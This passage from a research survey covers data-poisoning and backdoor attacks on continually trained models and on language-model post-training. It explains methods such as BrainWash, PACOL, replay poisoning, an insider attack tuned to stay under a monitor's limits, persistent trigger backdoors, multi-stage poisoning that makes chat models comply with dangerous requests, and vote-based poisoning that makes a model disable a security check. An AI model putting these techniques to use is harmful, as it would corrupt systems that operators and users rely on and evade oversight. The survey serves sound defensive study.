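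Scaling prevents model replacement, much as norm bounding does. The loss score is a weaker defense against backdoors because it measures only the loss on ordinary text. An attacker who trained properly on the assigned examples and added a few with a trigger would still lower that loss. The simulations in the 2025 paper tested whether the ratings could identify a participant who trained on extra data and one whose model was three steps behind, but they did not test a participant who was trying to plant a backdoor.

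## Making a continually trained model forget

A model that keeps training on new data loses some old abilities even when none of the data is poisoned. An attacker who supplies part of the new data can make the loss worse or choose which ability the model loses. The operator may not notice. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, point out that storage and privacy limits often prevent operators from keeping old data, so they have nothing to test the old abilities on.

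### False memories

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) attacked elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used version of the penalty on parameter change. Their model learned five tasks in a row, all made from MNIST digits. In one version, every task used all ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. In the other, each task was to tell two digits apart, starting with 0 and 1. The attacker left the first task's training data clean, but in later tasks added a small grey square to the corner of 1% of the images and gave those images a false label.

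After training, the model still classified 96% to 99% of clean images from the first task correctly. It often gave images with the square the attacker's label, although the attacker had never touched the first task's training data. On shuffled digits, with all four later tasks poisoned, accuracy fell to 68.6% when half of the first task's test images had the square, which implies that the model got about 39% of the marked images right. When the attacker poisoned only the last task, the model still got about 85% of them right, so the attack mostly failed. On the two-digit tasks, poisoning the last task alone reduced accuracy on marked images to about 54%, little better than guessing.

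The attacker has planted a backdoor that carries over to the first task. Umer and colleagues loosely describe this as the model forgetting the task, but its ability is intact on images without the square.

EWC's penalty doesn't prevent this because it barely restricts changes to parameters that had little effect on the old task's loss. It sets the importance $\omega_j$ to the squared derivative of that loss with respect to parameter $j$. The corner of an ordinary MNIST image is almost always black, so a weight that reads a corner pixel is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the loss. Its importance is therefore close to zero, and the model can learn to respond to the square with almost no penalty. When the poisoned task ends, EWC recomputes the importances, this time partly from poisoned examples. The weights that detect the square now count as important, and the penalty protects them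 during later tasks.

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) replaced the square with a frame too faint for people to see. They attacked EWC, two similar penalties and two versions of generated replay, which trains on synthetic imitations of old examples. The tasks showed the same digits at different angles. Without an attack, accuracy on the first task was 87% to 97%. With the attack, and with the frame on every test image of a digit other than 0, it was 10% to 12% for all five methods, about what a model would score by always answering "0".

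Generated replay should be harder to attack in this way, because the generator keeps producing clean images of the first task. Umer and Polikar therefore had the attacker mark images from the first task and add them to the data for later tasks. Unlike the attacker in the 2020 experiments, this one needs data from the first task.

### Two tasks and one parameter

False-memory attacks leave the model's old ability intact on ordinary inputs, whereas the remaining attacks destroy it. To measure the effect of these remaining attacks, researchers have to subtract the forgetting that would have happened without an attack.

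Suppose one parameter $\theta$ of a spam filter serves two tasks. The loss on pharmacy spam, which the filter learns first, is $(\theta-1)^2$, so the first round of training ends at $\theta=1$. The loss on cryptocurrency scams is $(\theta-2)^2$. The operator trains on the scams with a penalty on parameter change and minimises

$$(\theta-2)^2+\lambda(\theta-1)^2$$

With $\lambda=1$, the minimum is at 1.5 and the loss on pharmacy spam rises from 0 to 0.25, which is ordinary forgetting. If an attacker alters the new data so that its loss becomes $(\theta-4)^2$, the minimum moves to 2.5 and the loss on pharmacy spam rises to 2.25. The attacker caused 2.00 of this, and the other 0.25 would have occurred anyway.

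| Penalty $\lambda$ | Pharmacy loss, clean data | Pharmacy loss, poisoned data | Loss on genuine scams, clean data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A stronger penalty reduces both kinds of forgetting by the same factor, so the poisoned run always does nine times as much damage as the clean one. A stronger penalty also makes the filter worse at learning about genuine new scams.

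Researchers can distinguish forgetting caused by an attack from ordinary drift because they can repeat the training on clean data. An operator has only one training run, so an attack can look like ordinary drift.

### Flipped labels without the old data

In one-off training, correct examples outweigh a few wrong labels. If someone marks 1% of a spam filter's pharmacy spam as legitimate, the filter still learns to recognize pharmacy spam from the other 99%. In continual training, the operator may have deleted those emails by the time the filter is being trained on cryptocurrency scams. An attacker can then add a few old pharmacy emails, labeled as legitimate, to the new batch. Even if they make up only 1% of the batch, it contains no correctly labeled pharmacy spam to outweigh them.

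In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) tested this on sequences of five tasks. The attacker added mislabelled examples from the first task to the data for the fourth and fifth. The table shows the final accuracy on the first task, with their own attack, PACOL, in the last column. Synaptic intelligence (SI) is another penalty on parameter change. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Remedy and dataset | No attack | Flipped labels, 1% of data | Flipped labels, 3% | PACOL, 3% |
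| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 63.2 | 60.8 | 41.1 | 58.2 |
| SI, rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| Generated replay, rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 84.7 |
| Generated replay, split MNIST | 87.1 | 22.9 | 8.9 | 68.0 |
| Generated replay, split SVHN | 71.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 65.0 |
| Generated replay, split CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 | 76.3 |

Liu and Ditzler say that flipped labels do far more damage in continual learning than in one-off training, but they give no results for one-off training. As a rough comparison, Sun and colleagues found that flipped labels barely affected accuracy on MNIST in federated learning. The extra damage is not universal, though, since flipped labels lowered the accuracy of Liu and Ditzler's model by only a few points on CIFAR-10.

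Generated replay suffers surprisingly badly for a method that supplies correct examples of the old task. One possible reason is that, in the version Umer and Polikar describe, the model from the previous round labels these examples. Once flipped labels corrupt that model, it mislabels the generated images too, and the next round of training reinforces the errors.

### The same gradient with correct labels

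Old images with wrong labels are fairly easy to find in a batch of new ones. PACOL avoids both the old images and the wrong labels. Training data changes a model only through its gradient, so two batches with the same gradient have the same effect on that training step. The attacker takes images from the new task, keeps their labels and adjusts their pixels until their gradient resembles the one that flipped labels would produce:

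$$\min_{X'}\ \operatorname{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(X',Y_{\text{new}}),\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal L(X_{\text{old}},Y_{\text{flipped}})\Big)$$

$X'$ stands for the altered new images and $Y_{\text{new}}$ for their correct labels. $X_{\text{old}}$ are images from the old task with wrong labels $Y_{\text{flipped}}$. The distance is either Euclidean or based on the angle between the gradients. Because gradients change as the model trains, the attacker simulates some of the training and repeats the matching at several points.

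The attacker still needs a sample of old data to compute the target gradient, but doesn't need the victim's model. On split MNIST with 5% of the data poisoned, accuracy on the first task fell to 65.7% when the attacker had the model, and to 63.7% when the attacker used a surrogate model with a different design. Flipping labels instead reduced accuracy to 4.3%. PACOL is much weaker than label flipping, presumably because the limit on pixel changes prevents a close match to the target gradient.

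PACOL is, however, harder to filter out than label flipping. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of the new data and let several filters remove the 5% of examples that looked most unusual. On a two-digit subset of MNIST, a filter based on distance from the class average caught 98.5% of the examples with flipped labels but only 7.8% of PACOL's, compared with the roughly 5% that random removal would catch. One filter, a one-class support vector machine, did better on CIFAR-10. It draws a boundary around normal examples, and it caught 57.7% of PACOL's images when applied to the network's internal features.

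Han and colleagues also keep the labels and add noise to new images, but they train a separate network to generate the noise. Their method increases the loss on one chosen old task and penalises changes to the predictions for the others. On shuffled MNIST with EWC, accuracy on the first task was 90.3% after normal training, 86.6% with random noise added to the new images and 60.1% under the attack. Accuracy on each of the other four tasks fell by no more than about two points. Training on clean data without any protection against forgetting gave 80.6% on the first task, so the attack more than cancelled the benefit of EWC. However, the attacker has all the old training data and alters all the training images for the new task.

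### BrainWash

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has no data from earlier tasks, only the model's current parameters and the data for the next task the model will learn. The attacker also doesn't know which method the victim uses to reduce forgetting.

The model has a shared body and a separate output layer for each task, so the attacker can tell how many classes each old task had from its output layer. The attacker then creates stand-ins for the old data by model inversion. This method starts with an arbitrary image and a chosen label, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the model more confident in that label. Many meaningless patterns would also produce high confidence, so the method rewards smooth images and internal features whose averages match those stored in the network's normalisation layers.

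With stand-ins $(\hat x,\hat y)$ in hand, the attacker looks for noise $\delta$ that will do the most damage once the victim has trained on it. This is a bilevel problem, which the attacker simplifies by replacing the victim's training run with a single gradient step:

$$\max_{|\delta|<\epsilon}\ \sum_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\mathcal L(\hat x,\hat y;\,\tilde\theta(\delta)),\qquad \tilde\theta(\delta)=\theta^\star-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(X+\delta,Y;\,\theta^\star)$$

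Here $\theta^\star$ are the current parameters, $X$ and $Y$ are the new images and their labels, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. The attacker computes how the loss on the stand-ins would change with each pixel of noise, adjusts the noise accordingly and repeats. A "reckless" attacker does only this, while a "cautious" one also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task, in case the victim checks it.

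Abbasi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet into ten tasks each and tinyImageNet into twenty, and poisoned every example in the last task. They tested five penalty-based remedies. The table gives average forgetting on CIFAR-100 with a reckless attacker, measured as the percentage points of accuracy the model lost on old tasks after learning them. Small noise changes each pixel by at most 10% of its range, and large noise by at most 30%.

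| Remedy | Clean data | Random noise, small | BrainWash, small | Random noise, large | BrainWash, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EWC | 5.2 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 29.1 |
| AFEC | 2.9 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| ANCL | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 30.4 |
| MAS | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| RWALK | 6.0 | 5.1 | 14.5 | 25.5 | 21.6 |

The random-noise columns matter because poor-quality new images can cause forgetting by themselves. Under EWC, the attack with large noise cost the old tasks 29.1 points. Ordinary forgetting accounts for 5.2 of these, the added effect of random noise of the same size for 7.0, and the design of the attack's noise for the remaining 16.9. With RWALK, large random noise did more damage than the attack. The small-noise results are therefore better evidence, and they are stronger on miniImageNet, where BrainWash caused 5 to 30 points of forgetting and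 random noise caused 1 to 8.

The cautious attacker is not well hidden, because the attack also lowers accuracy on the new task. On CIFAR-100 with EWC and small noise, the cautious attacker reduced that accuracy from 68.3% to 58.8%, and the reckless attacker reduced it to 51.0%. A victim who checked would see the 58.8% but might not know that clean data would have given 68.3%.

As a defence, a stronger penalty reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the model considerably worse overall, much as in the two-task example. Deleting old data didn't help either, because the attacker could use stand-ins for it. Forgetting under EWC was 28.8 points with stand-ins and 28.2 with the real old data.

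### Poisoning what the model replays

When a model uses replay, attackers can also target the old examples it will see again. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, use a backdoor to attack generated replay, but the trigger is meant to be lost when the examples are generated.

The attacker adds triggers to some of the current task's images, using a network to design a different trigger for each image, and gives those images wrong labels. The classifier learns the backdoor but still passes tests on clean images from the current task. A generator learns to imitate the same data but keeps only its main features. It tends to lose the triggers, which follow no simple pattern, but it keeps the wrong labels. During the next task, when the operator no longer has the original images, the model therefore trains on generated ones that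 look ordinary but have wrong labels.

Kang and colleagues tested this mechanism directly. When 90% of the training images had such triggers, only about 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square appeared in the generated images nearly as often as in the training images.

On split MNIST, accuracy on old tasks fell to about 25% when a quarter of the images had triggers and wrong labels. Another 15% had triggers made for other images but kept their correct labels, so the classifier learned that a trigger works only on its own image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on old tasks fell to zero, as if there had been no replay. With 5% of each kind, accuracy on split MNIST stayed above 70%. But in a separate test, also with 5% of each kind, it fell from 90% to 35%, even though the attacker's surrogate had a different design from the victim. Knowing less about the victim shouldn't help an attacker,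 so the effect at low poisoning rates is uncertain. A filter that removed unusual replayed images helped a little, but accuracy on old tasks still fell below 50%.

Stored examples are harder for outsiders to reach once they are in the buffer. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, consider an insider who controls the software that picks stored examples for each batch. This insider changes no image, label or parameter, so the attack manipulates training without poisoning the data. A monitor checks that the number of replayed examples is normal and that the mix of classes stays close to the mix in the buffer. Within that limit, the insider solves

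$$\max_p\ \sum_c u_c\,p_c\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \operatorname{Div}(p,p_0)\le\delta$$

where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the batch, $p_0$ is the normal mix and $u_c$ is an estimate of the harm from replaying class $c$ more often, based on logged losses. One version measures the deviation $\operatorname{Div}$ by the share of the batch that moves between classes. With ten equally common classes and a limit of 10%, the insider could stop replaying one class altogether and give its share to another.

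Sharshar and colleagues tested plain replay and three refinements of it. On CIFAR-10, the refinements beat plain replay by 9 to 15 points without an attack, but by only 2 to 5 points under the stealthier version of the attack. That version left all four methods with 29% to 34% accuracy. Much of the forgetting happened even without an attack. With plain replay, accuracy on old tasks fell by 55 points without the attack and by 83 points with it.

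The reported deviations suggest that changes to the class mix are not the main cause of the damage. In three of the four CIFAR-10 tests of the version described above, 95% of batches used at most 5% of the permitted deviation, or half a percent of the batch. A batch had 50 stored examples, so moving one to another class would change the mix by 2%. The attack also favours examples with high losses within each class, which the monitor doesn't check. A monitor that counted how often each stored example was chosen might catch this.

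### Which remedies resist which attacks

| Remedy | Trigger planted in later tasks | Flipped labels on old examples | Altered new examples with correct labels | Attack on replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on parameter change | Fails | Largely fails at 3% of data | Loses a few points to PACOL, up to about 40 to BrainWash | Nothing to attack |
| Generated replay | Should resist, unless the attacker has old examples to mark | Fails at 1% on digits, mostly holds on CIFAR-10 | Loses 2 to 19 points to PACOL at 3% | Fails at high poisoning rates |
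| Stored replay | No result | No result | Also weakened by BrainWash | Accuracy roughly halves, but only an insider can do it |
| Separate parameters for each task | No result | No result | No result | Nothing to attack |

The entry for stored replay and BrainWash comes from the later conference version of *BrainWash*, which extends the attack to methods that replay from memory. With separate parameters, new data can't change the frozen parts that handle old tasks. But if the model has to identify which task an input belongs to, it needs a component shared by all tasks, which new data can still corrupt.

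Penalties don't rely on stored or generated examples that an attacker could corrupt, but they also give the model no correct old examples to counter false ones. Replay provides those examples, but it makes the model vulnerable when an attacker can influence them or their labels.

All these results come from image classifiers that are small by current standards. The false-memory experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 400 units, and both BrainWash and Amnesia used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. Abbasi and colleagues cite the continual training of large language models as a reason for concern but don't test any. Sharshar and colleagues leave language models to future work, but suggest that systems that retrieve or select past information could be vulnerable to similar attacks even without a replay buffer.

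## Poison that takes effect across later updates

Checking each new batch of data and testing the model after each update can catch poison that does immediate damage. But when a model keeps training, the damage can appear months after the poison enters. The model may pass every test on the day it is poisoned, and the batch that later triggers the damage may be clean.

### Choosing each example as the model changes

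When a model learns from a stream, an example's influence depends on when it arrives. Suppose a spam filter stores one number and moves it 10% of the way towards each new example. The last example has a weight of 0.1 in the final number, while one that arrived 20 updates earlier has a weight of only 0.1 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.012, so an attacker can distort the final number most by poisoning the last examples. If the filter instead takes shrinking steps, moving a fraction 1/(2t) of the way at update t, the first example counts about eleven times as much as the hundredth, and poisoning early examples has more effect.

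Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found a similar pattern when they attacked linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples. If only the final classifier mattered, the best place to attack was the end of the stream for learners with constant or slowly shrinking step sizes, and the start for those with fast-shrinking ones. If errors along the way also counted, the attacks mostly moved to the start. The attacks did the most damage to learners with fast-shrinking step sizes, probably because a few early examples largely determined the result. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging many successive classifiers as a defence but did not test it.

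Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, drop that assumption. Their attacker sees the current model $\theta_t$ and the incoming example $z_t$, and replaces the example with $a_t$ before the victim trains on it. The cost at each step is

$$\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)$$

where $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much the attacker changed the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The attacker minimises the expected sum of these costs over time, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.

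*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) treats poisoning across successive updates as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system. The model is the system's state, the training example is the control input, and the learner's update rule determines how the state responds. The attacker simulates future examples by sampling from those seen so far, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again when the next real example arrives.

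Zhang and colleagues also bound the extra cost to an attacker who doesn't know the future data. If the attacker's estimate of the data distribution is off by $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is at most $\gamma C_{\max}\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of one step. The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ it equals $9{,}900\,C_{\max}\varepsilon$, but the total cost can never exceed $100\,C_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. It still shows that the attacker's disadvantage shrinks as more examples arrive, provided that future data resembles past data.

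### Quiet preparation and sudden collapse

An attacker who does as much damage as possible at every step lowers accuracy gradually, which gives a monitor time to stop the training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that saves the damage for a single update. When a model takes a step of size $\beta$ on a batch $S$, its loss on validation data $V$ changes by approximately

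$$-\beta\,\nabla L(V;\theta)^\top\nabla L(S;\theta)$$

In normal training the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so the loss falls. The attacker uses many earlier updates to bring the model to parameters $\theta'$ at which the gradients strongly oppose each other:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \nabla L(V;\theta')^\top\nabla L(S;\theta')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L(V;\theta')\le L(V;\theta)+\delta$$

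Here $\delta$ is the increase in loss that the attacker expects the monitor to tolerate. An accuracy check measures how well the model does at its current parameters, but not how steeply the loss rises nearby. The batch $S$ can be entirely clean. Unlike a backdoor, this attack is triggered by training data, so the attacker never needs to alter a test input.

In a simulation of federated learning on CIFAR-10, 1,000 updates that prepared the model for the attack lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 82.09%. One further update on a clean batch then cut it to 27.66%. A single poisoned update without preparation cut it only to 72.07%. The attack needed less preparation when the last batch was also poisoned. Accuracy then fell to 34% with 200 preparatory updates, compared with 42% with 500 when the last batch was clean.

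These attackers submitted false parameter updates. Attackers who could only make faint changes to training images did much less damage. When the final batch was clean, accuracy dropped by about 4 points in one step. It dropped by 8 when Pang and colleagues also raised the momentum setting of the victim's training procedure, which someone who only supplies data could not do. When the final batch was also poisoned, the largest drops were 11 or 12 points, but the attacker altered every image in every batch. When the attacker altered 10% of the images, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

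Limiting the length of updates helps if the limit is strict, but strict limits also slow normal training. In the federated simulation, accuracy after the collapse was 62% to 74% with a limit of 1, depending on the strength of the attack, and 77% to 83% with a limit of 0.1. An operator could restore the model saved just before the collapse, but that model would still be sensitive to the same batch.

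### Backdoors in the parameters that change least

A backdoor planted in one task has to survive training on the next. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three standard backdoors in the first of five image tasks, and all three stopped working within a few more tasks. Heat maps for a picture of a dog show that this happened because the model shifted its attention from the trigger in the corner to the dog's face in the middle as training continued.

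Some parts of a network change more than others, however. Guo and colleagues picked the 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. Different tasks relied on largely separate neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks.

Their Latent Task Backdoor exploits this stability. The attacker controls the training of one task, for example by publishing a pretrained model that others will train further. Without access to the later tasks, the attacker can't observe which neurons will stay stable, so the attack picks those most important to the current task. It measures importance in the same way as elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The attacker slightly shifts the weights of these neurons and trains the model with the loss

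$$L(x^+,y^+)+\max\bigl(0,\;L(x,y)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

where $(x^+,y^+)$ are triggered examples with the attacker's label and $(x,y)$ are clean ones. Once the clean loss is below $\varepsilon$, the second term disappears and training concentrates on the backdoor. If the victim then uses EWC, its penalty helps to preserve the backdoor, as in the false-memory attacks.

In the Blind Task Backdoor, the attacker has no access to the data but tampers with the code that computes the loss, perhaps in a public repository. During training, the code adds triggers to some examples and minimises the loss on clean and triggered examples together, while limiting any rise in the combined loss on earlier tasks to a set tolerance. This backdoor's persistence is less surprising, because the malicious code keeps running during every later task.

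Guo and colleagues tested both attacks on six continual learning algorithms. Besides EWC and synaptic intelligence, they used XdG, which activates different neurons for each task, and LwF, which trains the model to keep reproducing its old predictions. The other two were replay methods, DGR, which generates its examples, and A-GEM, which stores them. Across two networks and three image datasets, the Latent Task Backdoor succeeded 82% to 95% of the time and usually reduced accuracy by no more than about five points. With LwF on CIFAR-10, the two attacks had average success rates of 90% and 92% over five tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for the standard backdoors.

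The Latent Task Backdoor also worked with other triggers. Small patches with random colours and positions did nearly as well as a fixed patch. When the trigger was an orange ball in a photographed scene, the attack succeeded 82% to 86% of the time. In a text classifier, adding a baseball player's name to posts about hockey made the model classify them as baseball 93% of the time on average over ten tasks. But a player's name is evidence that a post is about baseball, so some of these errors might occur without a backdoor.

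Two defences, SentiNet and I-BAU, barely reduced the attack's success rate, which stayed at 88% or higher. SentiNet finds the part of an image that determines the prediction and pastes it onto other images to see whether they all get the same label. I-BAU searches for small input changes that cause errors and retrains the model to resist them. However, Guo and colleagues had added a term to the attack's loss to evade each defence, so the results apply to an attacker who knows which defence the operator will use.

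### Triggers that clean training reinforces

An attacker can also choose a trigger so that clean training strengthens the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, do this for language models that users download and fine-tune. Their attack, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger phrase whose backdoor gradient points in a similar direction to that of an ordinary task, here judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each clean training step on that task then tends to lower the backdoor loss too.

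For an ordinary trigger made of rare words, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan raised the similarity to 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. On models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor still worked 99% to 100% of the time after further training on programming and mathematics.

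The second result depends on replay, in which users mixed clean examples of the original task into the new training data. Without these examples, the backdoor's success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell too. Freezing part of the network also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but accuracy on programming was only 9.8%, compared with 45.8% when the whole model could change. Steps that users take to prevent forgetting can thus preserve a backdoor they don't know about. A detector that examined the model's internal activations caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones.

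### Stopping the model from learning the next batch

Earlier attacks on continual learning mostly targeted what a model had already learned. In August 2026, Kluss and Bunzel described "learning blockers", which make a model worse at learning new data. One kind poisons a batch of training data so that the model fails to learn a later, clean batch.

In Label-Exchange, the attacker gives the images in an early batch a label that belongs to a later batch. For example, a model might train on 2s labelled "9" before it trains on any real 9s. Full-Tensor-Exchange does the reverse and puts images of 9s into the early batch under the label "2". In both cases, the later batch contradicts what the model has already learned.

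The other attacks use a copy of the model to make small changes to images. Attraction pulls the images in one batch towards the label of the other batch, so the model has trouble telling the two apart. Repulsion pushes them away from that label, which is meant to require a parameter change so large that the protection against forgetting resists it. Each has a Preceding version, which alters the earlier batch, and a Coincident version, which alters the batch that the attacker wants to stop the model from learning.

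| Attack | What the attacker alters | Effect on accuracy for the target batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label-Exchange | Labels in an earlier batch | Falls by up to 62 points on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10 |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Images in an earlier batch | Falls by up to 60 points on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, little or no harm with DER and some falls with ER-ACE and iCaRL |
| Attraction-Preceding | Images in an earlier batch, slightly | No change with DER; mostly small falls with ER-ACE; more rises than falls with iCaRL |
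| Repulsion-Preceding | Images in an earlier batch, slightly | Mostly falls of up to 10 points or no change, with some large rises |
| Attraction- and Repulsion-Coincident | Images in the target batch itself, slightly | Falls to near zero in almost all cases |

Kluss and Bunzel report running 4,480 simulations, though the numbers for the individual tests add up to 4,500. Half of the simulations had no attack and served as a comparison. On CIFAR-10, they used DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task, and two methods that replay stored examples, ER-ACE and iCaRL. On MNIST, they used only iCaRL.

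The near-zero accuracies are less remarkable than they look because they came from ordinary batch poisoning, in which the attacker altered the data the model was supposed to learn from. When the later batch was clean, only the two exchange attacks did serious damage. Label-Exchange probably works against iCaRL partly because iCaRL compares each new image with the average of the stored examples for each class. If many of the stored "9"s are really 2s, the average for 9 represents neither digit well.

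Both exchange attacks corrupt a whole batch, so anyone who looked at a few images would notice. Kluss and Bunzel left it to future work to test whether altering a small part of the batch would be enough. They also kept the tasks in one fixed order, so the results may partly reflect which digits or objects were adjacent. Full-Tensor-Exchange, for example, did the most harm on MNIST when the poisoned batch came first and the target batch last.

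To poison an earlier batch, an attacker must know something about what the model will learn later. Label-Exchange requires only a label that the model will learn later, Full-Tensor-Exchange requires images from the later batch, and the Preceding attacks require both that batch and a copy of the model. Kluss and Bunzel argue that this is plausible because a model's purpose is often known, and the data for later updates may exist before the operator uses it. They give the example of a cancer detection system that learns new types of cancer as researchers discover them.

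The example also shows that the assumption is hard to meet. An attacker who knows a cancer type's label before the system learns it would have to use that label in an earlier batch, where an operator could notice a class that isn't supposed to exist yet. The attacker also can't predict future batches from past ones, as in the control-theory attacks, because each batch contains a new class. The assumption is easier to meet if the operator publishes a list of planned classes, or if the attacker works for the company that collects the data.

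### Language models trained in successive stages

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. It then learns from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model on these pairs directly. Alternatively, developers can train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then use an algorithm called PPO to make the language model produce answers with higher rewards.

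Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks that poison more than one stage of post-training. The attacker tries to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests containing a trigger phrase. In the fine-tuning data, the attacker adds the phrase to some requests and replaces the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, the attacker also adds the phrase, and swaps the preferred and rejected answers.

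Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data produced an attack success rate above 90% right after fine-tuning. Clean DPO or PPO training then reduced that rate to nearly zero. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model when the attacker could also poison the DPO data.

| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
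| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the stages works better than using it all in one. The gain over poisoning DPO alone is only about seven points, and the percentages are of different datasets, so their sum is not a real budget. The 0.5% in fine-tuning is about 22 examples.

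With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, but poisoning both stages worked on the larger models (4 to 8 billion parameters). This is probably because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model generates. If the model always refuses, a corrupted reward model has no harmful answers to reward. Poisoned fine-tuning supplies those answers, and the corrupted reward model then keeps PPO from removing them.

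Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their experiments don't quite establish this, because in the successful attacks the next stage was already poisoned and so never suppressed the backdoor. A three-stage test, with clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, tests this more directly. The clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not bring it back. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

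The attacks that worked well together also used the same trigger in both stages, so they represent one attacker or a coordinated group. When separate attackers used different triggers, the later attacker's trigger made answers much more harmful with DPO, while the earlier one's had only a small effect. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Unrelated attackers therefore seem to gain little from each other.

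### Votes from ordinary users

Some providers periodically update their models on users' ratings of answers. Users can write prompts and vote, but they can't write the answers that enter the training data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way around this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the answer whenever it is false. Because the model wrote the false statement itself, the vote can reinforce it. The choice is random because training would have little left to reinforce if the model already gave the false answer every time.

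In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 rated answers came from the attacker, and the rest were ordinary feedback. A 7-billion-parameter model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the relevant question to each prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

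The attack can influence which of two statements the model chooses much more easily than what it writes in open-ended answers. The false facts never appeared in open-ended answers with up to 5,000 rated answers, up to 40% of them poisoned. They appeared in 16% of open-ended answers when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings. The attack was more effective on programming, where 60% of open-ended solutions switched off a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

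The effect also depends on the training method. The main results come from KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, the model chose the false statement in about 11% of tests, far below the 65% with KTO, and wrote it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the effects of the two methods comparable.

Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack. In multiple-choice tests on fake financial news, the model picked the false headline 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, perhaps because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction while the ordinary ones concern other subjects. A provider could limit how many ratings it uses from one account or on one subject, which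 would force the attacker to open more accounts or spread the ratings over a longer period.

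## Changing a graph to mislead the model trained on it

The attackers described so far supply the examples, updates or ratings that a model learns from. A model trained on a graph also uses each node's neighbours, so an attacker can change the prediction for a node by changing only its links.

Suppose a filter scores each account from 0 (spammer) to 1 (legitimate), averages that score with the scores of the account's contacts, and blocks the account if the result is below 0.5. A legitimate account scores 0.8 and its two contacts score 0.9 and 0.7, so the average is 0.8. If two spammers scoring 0 then link themselves to the account, the average drops to 2.4/5 = 0.48 and the filter blocks it.

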